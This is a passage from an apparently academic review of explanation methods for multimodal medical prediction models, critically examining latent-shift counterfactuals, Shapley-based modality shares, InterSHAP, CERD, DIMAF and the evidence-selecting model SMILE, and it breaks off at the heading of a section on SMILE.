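If we multiply the table code by 10 and divide by 10 all the weights that act on it in the classifier and the table decoder, the network gives every patient the same probabilities and reconstructions as before. But the gradient for the table code is ten times smaller, (0.002, −0.001), and the prediction flips only at λ = 140. By then the table numbers have moved by an average of 0.21 and the image numbers by 0.42, so the X-ray now counts as twice as important as the table, although both networks make the same predictions.

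The maps also change. When the prediction flips, the first image number has moved by 1.4 instead of 0.3, and the first table number, in its old units, has moved by 0.028 instead of 0.6. The decoders would therefore produce a larger change in the X-ray and almost none in the table.

The combined objective doesn't determine the scale, because the reconstruction and classification errors are the same in both networks. The scale depends on the random starting weights and the details of training, so two runs could produce equally good models that rank the modalities differently.

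Averaging over codes of such different lengths causes a separate problem. Suppose eight numbers in each code affect a prediction in the real model, each with a gradient of 0.01, and the other 4,600 image numbers have no effect. A shift then moves eight numbers in each code by the same amount, and each modality accounts for half of the fall in the probability. But the average gradient is 0.01 for the table and 0.08/4,608, or about 0.000017, for the image, so the table scores 576 times as high. Using totals instead of averages would fix this case, but thousands of tiny gradients in the image code could then add up to a large score.

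It is unclear how much this distorted the scores of actual patients, because Guarrasi and colleagues report how the scores correlate with radiologists' ratings but not how large the scores were. *LEMON* (2026) has a similar problem. It computes modality shares from a simpler model fitted around each prediction, and lists as future work normalising each modality's coefficients first, to make the shares less sensitive to scaling within a modality.

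One simple repair is to multiply each number in the code by its gradient before averaging or adding. Multiplying the code by 10 divides the gradient by 10, so the product doesn't depend on scale, but the score can still be wrong. In *Which Modality Decides*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to depend on text and ignore the image, then applied this kind of score to its inputs. The score gave the image 77.3% of the credit and ranked the text first for only 12% of the inputs. Shapley-based modality scores avoid the scale problem because they use only the model's outputs.

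### Accuracy on 820 patients

The data come from six Italian hospitals, which enrolled 820 patients in spring 2020. *AIforCOVID* (2021) introduced the dataset and several baseline models. The mild group has 384 patients, who went home or stayed in hospital without breathing support. The severe group has 436, who needed ventilation or intensive care, or died. A model that always predicted severe illness would be right 53% of the time.

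In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the patients after training on the rest, the model of Guarrasi and colleagues was right 76.75% of the time and the best baseline 76.90%. When they held out one hospital at a time, the accuracies were 74.21% and 74.30%. Neither difference is statistically significant, which they take as a sign that better explanations need not reduce accuracy. However, that baseline is a different kind of model, which feeds image features and clinical variables to a separate learning algorithm. Comparing the network with an identical one trained without the reconstruction errors would test more directly whether explanation lowers accuracy, but they do not report this comparison.

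Guarrasi and colleagues retrained the model on one modality at a time. Accuracy was 75.78% with the clinical table alone and 74.14% with the X-ray alone. Combining them raised accuracy about one percentage point above the table alone. They call this gain statistically significant, though the full model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.32 points across folds. The two modalities seem to contain much of the same information about prognosis. A network could therefore rely mostly on either one and be about equally accurate, so good accuracy can't confirm that the modality scores are right.

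### Four radiologists and three post-hoc methods

To check the explanations, Guarrasi and colleagues asked four radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, to assess 96 randomly chosen patients. Working alone, each radiologist used the X-ray and the clinical table to predict a mild or severe course. They then rated the importance of each modality from 1 to 5, selected the clinical variables that had helped most, and outlined the useful areas of the X-ray.

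The model was right for 76.77% of the patients and the radiologists for 68.75% to 76.04%, so the model beat the best radiologist by less than one patient in 96. It caught more of the severe cases than any radiologist (78.54%, against 43.75% to 70.83%) but also raised more false alarms than any of them.

The model's modality importance scores correlated with the radiologists' ratings at 0.77 to 0.84, and the radiologists' ratings correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.90. These correlations are high, but the paper doesn't specify whether scores for the two modalities were pooled to calculate the single correlation for each pair of raters. If they were, a model that always scored one modality higher would correlate well with radiologists who usually did the same, even if it could not tell one patient from another. If the modalities were treated separately, the correlations would show agreement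 about which patients' tables mattered most, but not about whether the table mattered more than the X-ray.

To compare their model with post-hoc methods, Guarrasi and colleagues applied integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP to their trained network and used the overlap score to measure how well each explanation matched the radiologists' choices. For the clinical table, the overlap is the number of variables that both the method and the radiologist selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. The scores below are percentages, and the last row is the average over the six possible pairs of radiologists.

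| Compared with a radiologist | Overlap on the X-ray | Overlap on the clinical table |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | 62.75 | 52.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.20 | 53.10 |
| LIME | 62.90 | 52.70 |
| SHAP | 63.10 | 53.05 |
| Another radiologist | 62.10 | 53.52 |

On the X-ray, the methods' scores differed by at most 0.45 points, and each had a standard deviation of about 3 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. The built-in explanation was as plausible as the post-hoc ones. All four methods agreed with the radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other.

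Despite this result, the four methods may have given different explanations. Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 100 squares, and two heatmaps each cover 63 of them and nothing outside. The heatmaps overlap the outline equally, but they may share only 26 squares with each other. Guarrasi and colleagues don't report how well the methods agreed with one another, so a doctor with all four maps for one patient might still find that they differ.

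The comparison also doesn't test whether a model designed for explanation is easier to explain than an ordinary one, because all four methods explained the same jointly trained network. If learning to reconstruct the X-ray made the network's codes more sensible, integrated gradients would have benefited too. Testing this would require a second network trained only to classify.

The overlap scores also barely changed when the model was trained on X-rays alone. This version was less accurate than the full model, but its average overlap on the X-ray was 62.6, compared with the full model's 62.75. Guarrasi and colleagues interpret this as robustness to a missing modality. It could also mean that the score is too insensitive to detect changes in the model.

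The size of the regions may explain part of the overlap. If two unrelated regions each cover three quarters of an image, they share about 56% of it and together cover about 94%, which is an overlap of 60. Guarrasi and colleagues cropped each X-ray to the lungs, and COVID-19 can affect large parts of them. They don't report the size of the outlines or the score of a map that colours in both lungs completely. The earlier study by Cohen and colleagues used an image code of the same length but scored the maps against the outlines of particular abnormalities. Latent shift's average overlap in that study ranged from 2 for a collapsed lung to 35 for an enlarged heart.

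Guarrasi and colleagues call the reader study a sanity check, the phrase Adebayo and colleagues used for their randomisation test. Unlike that test, the reader study measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An occlusion test on the 96 patients, or a randomised classifier, would have given some evidence about faithfulness, but Guarrasi and colleagues report neither.

They do show four cases. In the two the model got right, its explanation closely matched the radiologist's. In the two it got wrong, the highlighted image regions hardly overlapped, and for the patient who became severely ill, none of the important clinical variables matched. They suggest that the model erred because it used the wrong features. If this held in general, disagreement with a radiologist could warn that a prediction may be wrong, but two failures are too few to tell.

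### What the decoder can lose

Every map in this method compares two reconstructions, neither of which is the patient's actual X-ray. Anything the decoder fails to reproduce is missing from both, so the map gives it no importance, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

The image autoencoder has a mean squared error of 0.03 on pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or 0.04 on X-rays from hospitals it had not trained on. Guarrasi and colleagues say these small values confirm a high-quality reconstruction. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so a typical pixel is off by about a sixth of the range from black to white. If an image's pixel values were spread evenly over that range, a uniform mid-grey rectangle would have an error of 0.083. The error on the tabular data is 0.04, so a typical scaled value is off by 0.2, which would be 16 years if ages ran from 20 to 100.

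An average error is also a poor measure of small details. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels is 0.2% of the image. If the decoder erased such a patch and left each of its pixels off by 0.3, the mean squared error would rise by less than 0.0002, which would not show in a reported error of 0.03.

Cohen and colleagues tested codes of different lengths. Reconstructions from very short codes lost small features such as ribs, while with very long codes the changes made by shifting the code became spotty and no longer seemed to alter the disease. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers, the length Guarrasi and colleagues also use. Explanations from longer codes overlapped more with experts' outlines but looked worse, which made Cohen and colleagues doubt the overlap score.

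When they also gave their three classifiers reconstructions of the X-rays, the average output fell by 0.12 for X-rays with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. The classifiers were apparently using something that the autoencoder had removed, and latent shift cannot show what it was.

The joint model avoids part of this problem, because its classifier works directly on the image code and never uses a reconstruction. But nothing forces the classifier and the decoder to use the same parts of the code. Suppose 100 of the 4,608 numbers matter to the classifier and the decoder ignores them. A shift could flip the prediction by changing only those 100, and the X-rays reconstructed before and after the shift would be identical. In a less extreme case, the X-ray would change a little, in places that have little to do with the flip.

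One could check for this by feeding the altered X-ray and table back into the encoders and seeing whether the prediction still flips. If the prediction returned to its original value, the altered X-ray and table would not show the real reason for the flip. Guarrasi and colleagues check the flip only on the shifted code.

### Built in, added afterwards, or both

Guarrasi and colleagues call their explanations intrinsic throughout the paper, but they classify their own method as a "hybrid between during and post-hoc modelling". The network is designed to support the explanation, but the explanation itself comes from gradients and a search, which are post-hoc techniques.

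The decoders fail the stricter test for built-in explanations, because deleting both after training would not change any prediction. The search for λ also starts only after the network has made its prediction. The built-in part is a constraint on training, which requires the codes to retain enough information to rebuild the inputs.

Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore applies to part of the method. The gradient and the flip come directly from the real classifier, with no approximating model. But the decoder that turns the code into an image is learned, and a radiologist can't tell from the heatmap where it has made errors.

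### Later uses of latent shift

Several later studies build on the separately trained version. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) uses it to compare classifiers. It creates a counterfactual X-ray that lowers one classifier's output, then gives that X-ray to a second classifier. If the second output also falls, the two classifiers probably rely on the same features. For example, if removing the signs of a collapsed lung also lowered the output of a chest-tube classifier, the collapsed-lung classifier might be using the tube as a shortcut. According to the study, an image changed just enough to cross the 0.5 threshold is not always a reasonable counterfactual. The joint model stops at the first step that flips the class, so its map for a borderline patient may show only very slight changes.

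*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares two ways of using a counterfactual on chest X-rays, brain scans and measurements of pressure in the body. One subtracts the counterfactual from the input, and the other uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients, in place of the usual black image. The study favours the second, which combines a generated counterfactual with a post-hoc attribution method. Guarrasi and colleagues tested integrated gradients and latent shift as alternatives, but their network could supply both parts of this combination.

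With clinical tables, another problem is that a shift can alter variables no patient can change, such as age. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes an earlier method that searches an autoencoder's latent space while holding these variables fixed. It also describes methods that train the classifier and the counterfactual generator together, as Guarrasi and colleagues do.

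Some newer methods for X-rays choose a direction without the classifier's gradient. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) finds directions in an autoencoder's latent space that correspond to user-defined concepts and moves the code along them. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues adapt large pretrained image generators instead of training an autoencoder. They report that the resulting counterfactuals can be used to detect shortcut learning in a medical classifier and help reduce it.

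Hasić and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a shortcut whose location they knew. They printed a hospital marker on some of the X-rays in a public collection, so that it predicted the label "abnormal", and trained a classifier on images and reports until it relied on the marker. Their method then searched for small, realistic edits to the X-ray and report that would change the prediction, using image and text generators but no gradients from the classifier. The edited region had an overlap score of 0.84 with the marker, compared with 0.15 for the best attribution method they tested. Unlike the COVID-19 study, this test has a known right answer, but a printed marker is much easier to remove cleanly than a hazy area in a lung. The search took 45 to 71 seconds per patient, and they caution that a flipped prediction doesn't guarantee that the altered X-ray makes clinical sense.

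## Measuring how much each type of data contributed

Shapley-based modality scores avoid the scale problem of the COVID-19 model, but models that use one modality to interpret another still pose a problem for them.

### A heatmap and a highlighted word

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop explaining multimodal models one modality at a time. The main example is a hypothetical model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One tool draws a heatmap over the hazy part of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough" in the note. Both explanations look plausible to a clinician. But the heatmap and the highlighting could look the same whether the model combined the haze with the cough or used only the word "cough", which often accompanies the pneumonia label in the training data.

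One problem is that software usually scales a heatmap to its own maximum, so the brightest patch looks the same whether it raised the probability by 0.40 or by 0.004. Printing the size of the effect would reveal when a model ignores the X-ray, but it would not be enough for a model whose inputs interact. For example, if a normal BNP makes a model give less weight to a wide heart shadow, the effect of the width depends on the BNP, and a heatmap cannot show that.

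Agarwal proposes several tests for multimodal explanations. One replaces a modality with a neutral input, such as a blank image, and compares the change in the output, Δf, with the change in that modality's explanation, ΔE. It requires

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. An explanation that barely changes when the output collapses fails. Agarwal also wants the test to catch explanations that exaggerate a modality's role, but the inequality only sets a minimum. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δf is zero and any heatmap passes, including the misleading one in the pneumonia example.

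Another test hides the parts of one modality that the explanation highlights, and the explanation passes if the model's output falls. A correct heatmap can still fail if the other modality contains the same information, because the model can use that instead. Redundant information can cause the same problem in the remove-and-retrain benchmark.

### Three models with the same 50/50 split

Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the modalities in S. With an X-ray (X) and blood results (B), the Shapley value of the X-ray is

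φ(X) = ½[v(X) − v(∅)] + ½[v(X, B) − v(B)]

The two brackets are the two orders from the earlier SHAP example. Swapping X and B gives the value for the blood results.

Three models each give a score of 0 with no data and 1 with both modalities. The first gives 1 only when it has both, the second adds half a point for each, and the third gives 1 with either one alone.

| Model | X-ray only | Blood only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
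|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| Adds half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

In the model that needs both inputs, the X-ray contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, an average of 0.5. In the additive model, it contributes 0.5 in either position. In the model that can work with either input alone, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, which also averages 0.5. All three models therefore receive a 50/50 split.

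Without the X-ray, the score drops to 0 in the first model and to 0.5 in the second, and stays at 1 in the third, so a doctor who suspects that the X-ray is unusable would want to know which model she has. The three models have different values in the last column of the table, which shows v(X, B) − v(X) − v(B) + v(∅), the part of the output that the modalities' separate effects don't account for.

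### Shares for text and images

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use Shapley values to measure how far a vision-language model relies on each modality. Their method treats every image patch and every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate player. It hides random subsets, estimates a Shapley value φ for each player, and adds up the absolute values within each modality:

text share = Σ|φ(text)| / (Σ|φ(text)| + Σ|φ(image)|)

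The image share is the remainder. An older approach measured how much accuracy fell without the image, but it can't detect that a model relied on the image when its answer was wrong, since accuracy on that case is zero with or without the image. MM-SHAP uses only the model's output, so it also works on wrong predictions. Across six general-purpose models, it found that CLIP used text and images about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and the ALBEF models relied more on text. Earlier studies had suggested that such models all rely more on the same type of data.

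With one image patch and one word, MM-SHAP gives all three models in the table a score of 50%, so it cannot distinguish them. Its use of absolute values causes another problem. Suppose a model's output is the sum of +0.2 for each of two words, +0.3 for one patch of an X-ray and −0.3 for another. The image share is 0.6/1.0, or 60%, yet deleting the whole X-ray would leave the output unchanged. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values to measure whether a modality is active, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the output. But a clinician could easily read "60% image" as a measure of how much the prediction depends on the X-ray.

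### Measuring the interaction itself

The Shapley value gives half of any interaction to each modality. InterSHAP, from Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, takes it out again. For two modalities, it computes

φ(XB) = ½[v(X, B) − v(X) − v(B) + v(∅)]

and subtracts this from each modality's Shapley value to leave what the modality contributes alone. The score is the interaction's share of the total, with every term taken as an absolute value. For a single patient, the model that needs both modalities scores 100% and the additive model 0%.

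The model that needs only one of the two findings scores 33%, even though it never combines them. Its interaction is negative, but InterSHAP takes the absolute value, which removes the sign. A mid-range InterSHAP score can therefore mean either that a model combines two findings or that it receives the same finding twice.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on artificial data. A trained network scored 0.2% when only one modality contained the answer, 98.0% when the answer depended on a comparison between two modalities, and 38.6% when both modalities contained the same information. A network trained on pure noise scored 57.8%, so a high score doesn't mean that the interactions are useful.

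They then applied the measure to intensive care records, which combine hourly measurements with fixed facts such as age. Interaction between the two types of data made up 1.2% and 6.8% of the behaviour of two models that predicted diagnosis codes, and 11.0% and 12.3% for models of the same two designs that predicted death. On RNA and protein data from single blood-forming cells, the scores were below 2%. These averages over all cells hide a larger effect in the rarest cell type (97 of 7,132 cells), where interaction supplied 0.45 of the 0.52 rise in predicted probability.

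Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, examined four networks that predict survival with a brain tumour from tissue slides and gene activity. The InterSHAP scores for interaction between the two modalities were only 3.0% to 4.8%. Even a network that multiplies the two modalities' codes scored only 3.7%. The network with the highest score was the least accurate, with a C-index (the probability that a model puts two patients in the right order of survival) of 0.636, against 0.807 to 0.819 for the others. If a model is close to additive, explaining the slide and the genes separately loses little, so Agarwal's objection would matter less for these four networks than for a model that needs both inputs together.

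These low percentages depend on several choices, including what replaces a missing modality. For one network, Swift and colleagues got 3.03% with average values, 3.51% with values from other patients, and 12.13% with zeros, which are unlike any real patient's data. Suppose the model that needs both modalities looks for one finding in each, and each finding occurs independently in half of all patients. If a random patient's data replaces whatever is missing, the model's average output for a patient with both findings is 0.25 when both modalities are missing, 0.5 when either one is missing, and 1 when neither is. The patient's InterSHAP score falls from 100% to 33%, although the model is the same.

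The measured interaction between two findings also depends on the output scale. If each finding doubles the risk, the risk rises from 1 to 2 with one finding and to 4 with both, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add, so the interaction is zero. Swift and colleagues used the logarithm of risk for this reason.

Their printed formula also differs from the original. It adds the interaction to Shapley values that each already include half of it. The model that needs both modalities would therefore get 33% instead of 100%. They report 99.7% for a test of that type, so their program probably uses the original definition.

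Other methods look for interactions in more detail. *MultiSHAP* (2025) scores every pair of an image patch and a word, with a positive score if the two contribute more together than separately and a negative score if they overlap or conflict. This is closer to what Agarwal asks for, since it could link "cough" to a particular patch of the lung. Other papers use InterSHAP to evaluate training methods. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a term that encourages interaction during training and reports a rise in InterSHAP from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data. This result shows a change in the model's behaviour, but not whether the change helps patients.

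### A prediction that adds up eleven branches

CERD, the brain-disorder model by Wan and colleagues, divides credit among the modalities as part of making its prediction. It turns each of four modalities into a short sequence of codes and generates codes to replace missing ones. A fusion layer mixes the codes, then averages them into one list of features per modality.

Eleven branches read the features. One global branch reads all four modalities, four branches read one each, and six read a pair each. If p(b) stands for branch b's own probabilities for the possible diagnoses, the weighted sum is

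p = Σ w(b) × p(b)

The weight w(b) is the product of reliability, confidence and a preference for the branch, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Reliability is 1 for measured data and lower for generated data. Confidence is 1 if the branch puts all its probability on one diagnosis and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. The model learns the preference for each branch in training, and it stays fixed afterward.

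CERD scores each modality by dividing each branch's contribution to the predicted diagnosis equally among the modalities that the branch reads.

Wan and colleagues tested CERD on two datasets. ADNI has brain scans, genetic data, clinical assessments and biological samples from 2,116 participants who are cognitively normal or have mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. ABCD follows adolescents, and the task was to sort 3,000 of them into three levels of ADHD symptoms. CERD's accuracy was 65.72% on ADNI, compared with 64.78% for the next best method, and 63.16% on ABCD, compared with 62.77%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. The advantage was clearer when the researchers removed data at test time. With one modality missing on ADNI, CERD's F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 5.9 points higher than that of the next best method.

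They also tested whether the explanatory part reduces accuracy. They removed all branches except the global one, which also removed the modality scores, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 62.47% on ADNI and 60.98% on ABCD, or about ten fewer correct predictions on each test set. So the explanatory part did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it. This may be because training also requires every branch to predict the diagnosis by itself, which gives the network more feedback.

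The evidence that the modality scores are right is weaker. In the comparison with Shapley-based rankings, CERD and two separately trained classifiers all ranked brain scans first on ADNI, and behaviour and environment first on ABCD. This agreement is evidence about which data are informative, but different models can rely on the same data differently. In a second check, Wan and colleagues replaced each modality with a generated version, and its score fell every time, for example from 27.5% to 16.8% for genetics on ADNI. But the formula gives generated data a lower reliability, so a drop is likely whatever the network has learned. An occlusion test, which would compare each score with how much the output changes when the modality is removed, would measure faithfulness more directly.

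The scores also can't show evidence against a diagnosis. Suppose a brain-scan branch gives Alzheimer's disease a probability of 0.90, a biological-sample branch gives it 0.30, and the two have equal weight. The combined prediction is 0.60, and brain scans get 75% of the credit and biological samples 25%. That 25% looks like support for Alzheimer's, even though the biological-sample branch put a probability of 0.70 on the other two diagnoses.

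### Whether the built-in split is unique

The global branch receives all the data that a single-modality branch receives, so it could compute the same function. For example, a version of CERD could use only brain scans and genetics, with genetics having no influence. The genetics branch would spread its probability evenly, so its confidence would be 0 and it would get no weight. The brain-scan branch and the global branch would compute the same function of the scan, and both would give a patient a probability of 0.90.

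The learned preferences alone now determine how the weight divides between these two branches. If the brain-scan branch gets 0.8 and the global branch 0.2, the scan receives 0.8 plus half of 0.2, or 90% of the credit. With the weights reversed, the scan receives 0.2 plus half of 0.8, or 60%. Genetics gets the remaining 10% or 40%, although its true influence is zero in both cases.

Both versions give every patient the same prediction, and each branch's own prediction is also the same. The training objective therefore has the same value for both and can't favour either. Requiring each branch to predict the diagnosis by itself doesn't help, because it pushes the global branch to learn whatever the single-modality branches learn. The split is arithmetically exact, as Wan and colleagues state, but it isn't unique. Comparing the modality scores from several training runs would show how much they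 vary in practice.

This problem also arises in statistical models that add up single-variable effects and interactions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan et al., 2019) shows that one function can look like an "and" rule, an "or" rule or neither, depending on how much of it the modeller writes into the interaction term. The paper's algorithm counts as interaction only the variation that no smaller set of variables can explain, and moves the rest into the single-variable terms without changing the predictions. In the example above, this would give genetics no credit in either version, because the global branch's output depends only on the scan.

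The resulting split is unique only for a given population. For the model that needs both findings, if the findings occur independently, interaction accounts for one third of the variation in the output when half the patients have each finding and 82% when one in ten has each. Two hospitals with different patient populations could therefore run the same model and get different, equally correct splits. The algorithm works on tree-based models and other piecewise-constant functions, so applying it to CERD would first require approximating the network.

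### Shared and modality-specific codes

Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled and Interpretable Multimodal Attention Fusion for Cancer Survival Prediction*, try to separate modality-specific information from shared information before measuring how much each contributes. Their model, DIMAF, predicts cancer survival from tissue slides and gene activity. It produces two "specific" codes from attention within a single modality and two "shared" codes from attention between the modalities. A training penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two specific codes, and between the specific and shared codes. A version of SHAP for neural networks then measures how much each code contributed to the predicted risk.

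Eijpe and colleagues also trained the model without the penalty, on the same four types of cancer. The average C-index was 0.711 without the penalty and 0.715 with it, but the shared codes' contribution rose from 47% to 75% of the total, while the slide-specific code's fell from 31% to 8%. They conclude that much of the useful information is shared and that, without the penalty, the model wrongly stores it in the specific codes. Another reading is that survival data alone do not determine the division, and that the penalty selects one of many possible divisions. Each set of scores may correctly describe its own network, but a result such as "75% of the prediction comes from shared information" would then depend as much on the training objective as on cancer.

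The separation is also incomplete. On a scale where 0 means independent, the dependence between specific and shared codes fell from 0.97 to 0.67 on average, but only to 0.93 for kidney cancer. The word "shared" is ambiguous too, because a code computed from both modalities could hold information that each contains separately or information that only the combination provides. A Shapley value for the whole code doesn't show whether the model needs both modalities or could use either one.

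DIMAFx, a successor described in *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2026), makes the codes easier to interpret. It represents slides by recurring tissue patterns, which a pathologist labelled, and gene activity by known biological pathways. In breast cancer, the most influential features were shared between the two data types. One linked solid tumour growth to a pathway that responds to oestrogen, which fits what is known about the disease.

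The model's accuracy is also least certain for breast cancer. Many of those patients were still alive when the data ended, which biases the ordinary C-index upwards. On a measure that corrects for this, the version of DIMAFx that used only slides did best, and a simple model that used only age and sex came second. The explanations of how genes and tissue interact therefore come from a model that did no better on the corrected measure than one that used no gene data.

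## Models that choose their own evidence

CERD gives each modality a share of the credit, but it doesn't show a doctor which part of the scan mattered. Some models select specific evidence before they predict. A selector network picks a few patches of the X-ray and a few blood values, the software blanks out everything else, and a predictor network makes the diagnosis from the selected data. For the woman with the suspected enlarged heart, the model might keep her BNP and 20 patches around the heart, and her doctor could see exactly the data the predictor received. This seems to avoid Rudin's objection to approximate explanations, because there is no separate explanation model that could disagree with the diagnostic model.

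Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) apply this design to several types of medical data at once in *SMILE*. They present their model, also called SMILE, as more faithful than a trained network explained afterward with LIME or SHAP, and compare the two approaches directly.

### How SMILE selects and predicts

SMILE gives each modality its own selector, which scores every element of the input. An element is a single number in a table of gene measurements, a square patch of an image, or a connection between two regions in a map of brain activity. SMILE keeps the k highest-scoring elements and sets the rest to zero. An encoder turns each masked input into a latent code, and a classifier predicts from the joined codes.

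Gradients cannot pass through the yes-or-no choice to keep or drop an element, so SMILE uses a softened version during training. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them to weights between 0 and 1. It does this k times and keeps the highest weight each element received.

Training minimises

−I(Y; Z̃) + β × [I(Z̃₁; Z₁) + … + I(Z̃ₘ; Zₘ)], with at most k elements kept per modality

Here Y is the diagnosis, Z₁ is the code of the first modality's full input, Z̃₁ is the code of its masked input, and Z̃ joins the masked codes of all m modalities. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards masked inputs that predict the diagnosis, and in practice it is an ordinary classification error. The rest is a compression term, weighted by β, which penalizes information that the masked input retains about the full one.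 Researchers call this kind of objective an information bottleneck.

The compression term can distinguish between sets of features that a limit of k elements treats as equal. Suppose two pairs of genes separate sick from healthy people equally well, but within each group the values of one pair vary widely while those of the other cluster tightly. Both pairs satisfy a limit of two genes, but the compression term favours the clustered pair because its values carry less information. Yang and colleagues cannot measure the information in a whole scan, so they estimate it from the latent codes. The estimate is exact only if the encoders lose no information, an assumption that they themselves call over-optimistic.

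SMILE makes its predictions from a small part of its input. It sorted breast cancers into five classes with 87.3% accuracy, using 30 of 1,000 gene-expression values, 30 of 1,000 measurements of DNA methylation (chemical tags that regulate genes) and 30 of 503 microRNAs (short molecules that also regulate genes). On 751 patients with COVID-19, it predicted severe or mild symptoms from 20 of 81 clinical features and a small set of CT patches (30 in the paper's main text, 60 in its appendix). Its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best competing method. It also had the highest accuracy on Alzheimer's disease (85.1%), although a competing method ranked those patients better, with an AUC of 91.6% against 90.3%.

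Selecting evidence evidently did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. But each selector is a network that takes its entire modality as input, so the accuracy is that of the selectors and the classifier together. It does not prove that 90 gene measurements contain enough information for the diagnosis.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

For comparison, Yang and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to another multimodal model with the same encoders but no selectors. They kept only the image regions each method marked as important and measured how far the confidence in the predicted class fell. They also measured stability as the largest change in an explanation after a small change to the input. Lower values are better on both measures.

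| | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence, COVID-19 scans | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| Fall in confidence, glaucoma images | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Largest change, COVID-19 scans | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Largest change, glaucoma images | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE did best in every row, but the confidence test is unfair because SMILE's classifier was trained on masked images and the comparison model on complete ones. A few patches on a blank background are normal input for SMILE but unlike anything in the other model's training data. In the remove-and-retrain benchmark, this kind of mismatch caused most of the fall in accuracy, and here it could account for the entire 6.2-point gap between SMILE and LIME on the COVID-19 scans.

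It is also unclear what the fall in confidence means for SMILE. SMILE already predicts from the selected regions alone, so keeping only those regions should not change its confidence. A fall of 30.2% implies a comparison with some other prediction, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. It may be a prediction from the complete image, which SMILE's classifier was not trained to handle.

The test also compares explanations of two different networks. If the comparison model relies on faint haze spread over both lungs, no 30 patches can preserve its confidence, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly. A fairer test would give the regions chosen by all three methods to one network trained on masked images.

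The stability scores are easier to accept. LIME works from randomly altered copies of the image, so its explanation can vary even when the image does not, and a trained selector doesn't have this source of noise. But the scores support weaker conclusions, because a selector that always picked the same patches would get a perfect score of zero.

### Encoding the answer in the choice of evidence

A selector and a predictor that train together can also learn a code in which the choice of evidence conveys the diagnosis. For example, a selector could use all of the woman's data to classify her heart, then keep the creatinine from her three blood values whenever it classifies the heart as enlarged and the haemoglobin whenever it classifies the heart as normal. The predictor would learn to predict "enlarged" whenever it received a creatinine value, regardless of what that value was. The model would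 be accurate, but her doctor would wrongly believe that the diagnosis was based on her kidney function.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training can reward this behaviour. They studied L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together. L2X keeps the same number of features for every case, whereas INVASE pays a penalty per feature and can keep more for one patient than for another. In general form, such training maximises the average of

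log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

where s marks the selected features, m(x, s) is the input with the others hidden, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label y, and R(s) grows with the number of selected features. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are no more classes than features. Under these conditions, the best possible selector picks at most one feature per case. The proof runs roughly as follows:

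1. Assign a different feature to each class. There are enough features to do this.
2. The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the class. It then selects only the feature assigned to that class.
3. The predictor recognises the class from the position of the visible feature and gives it a probability of 1. The first term reaches its maximum, log 1 = 0.
4. Selecting more features cannot improve the first term and increases the penalty, so no such solution is optimal.

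A selector can encode the label in its choice of features, regardless of their values. When the label is uncertain, the selector can encode a probability instead, because combinations of features supply more codes. For example, an image of 784 pixels contains 306,936 different pairs of pixels, and each pair could stand for a different probability.

Jethani and colleagues let L2X keep only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw every pixel. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have inferred the selector's decision from the pixel's location, although no one had designed L2X to encode its decisions this way.

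Joint training also favours leaving out a feature that only determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart may be most informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can read the troponin, keep the appropriate image and drop the troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether it was abnormal. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24.3% to 61.5% of cases and INVASE in 37.6% to 47.2%, although it mattered in every case.

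### Whether SMILE could do the same

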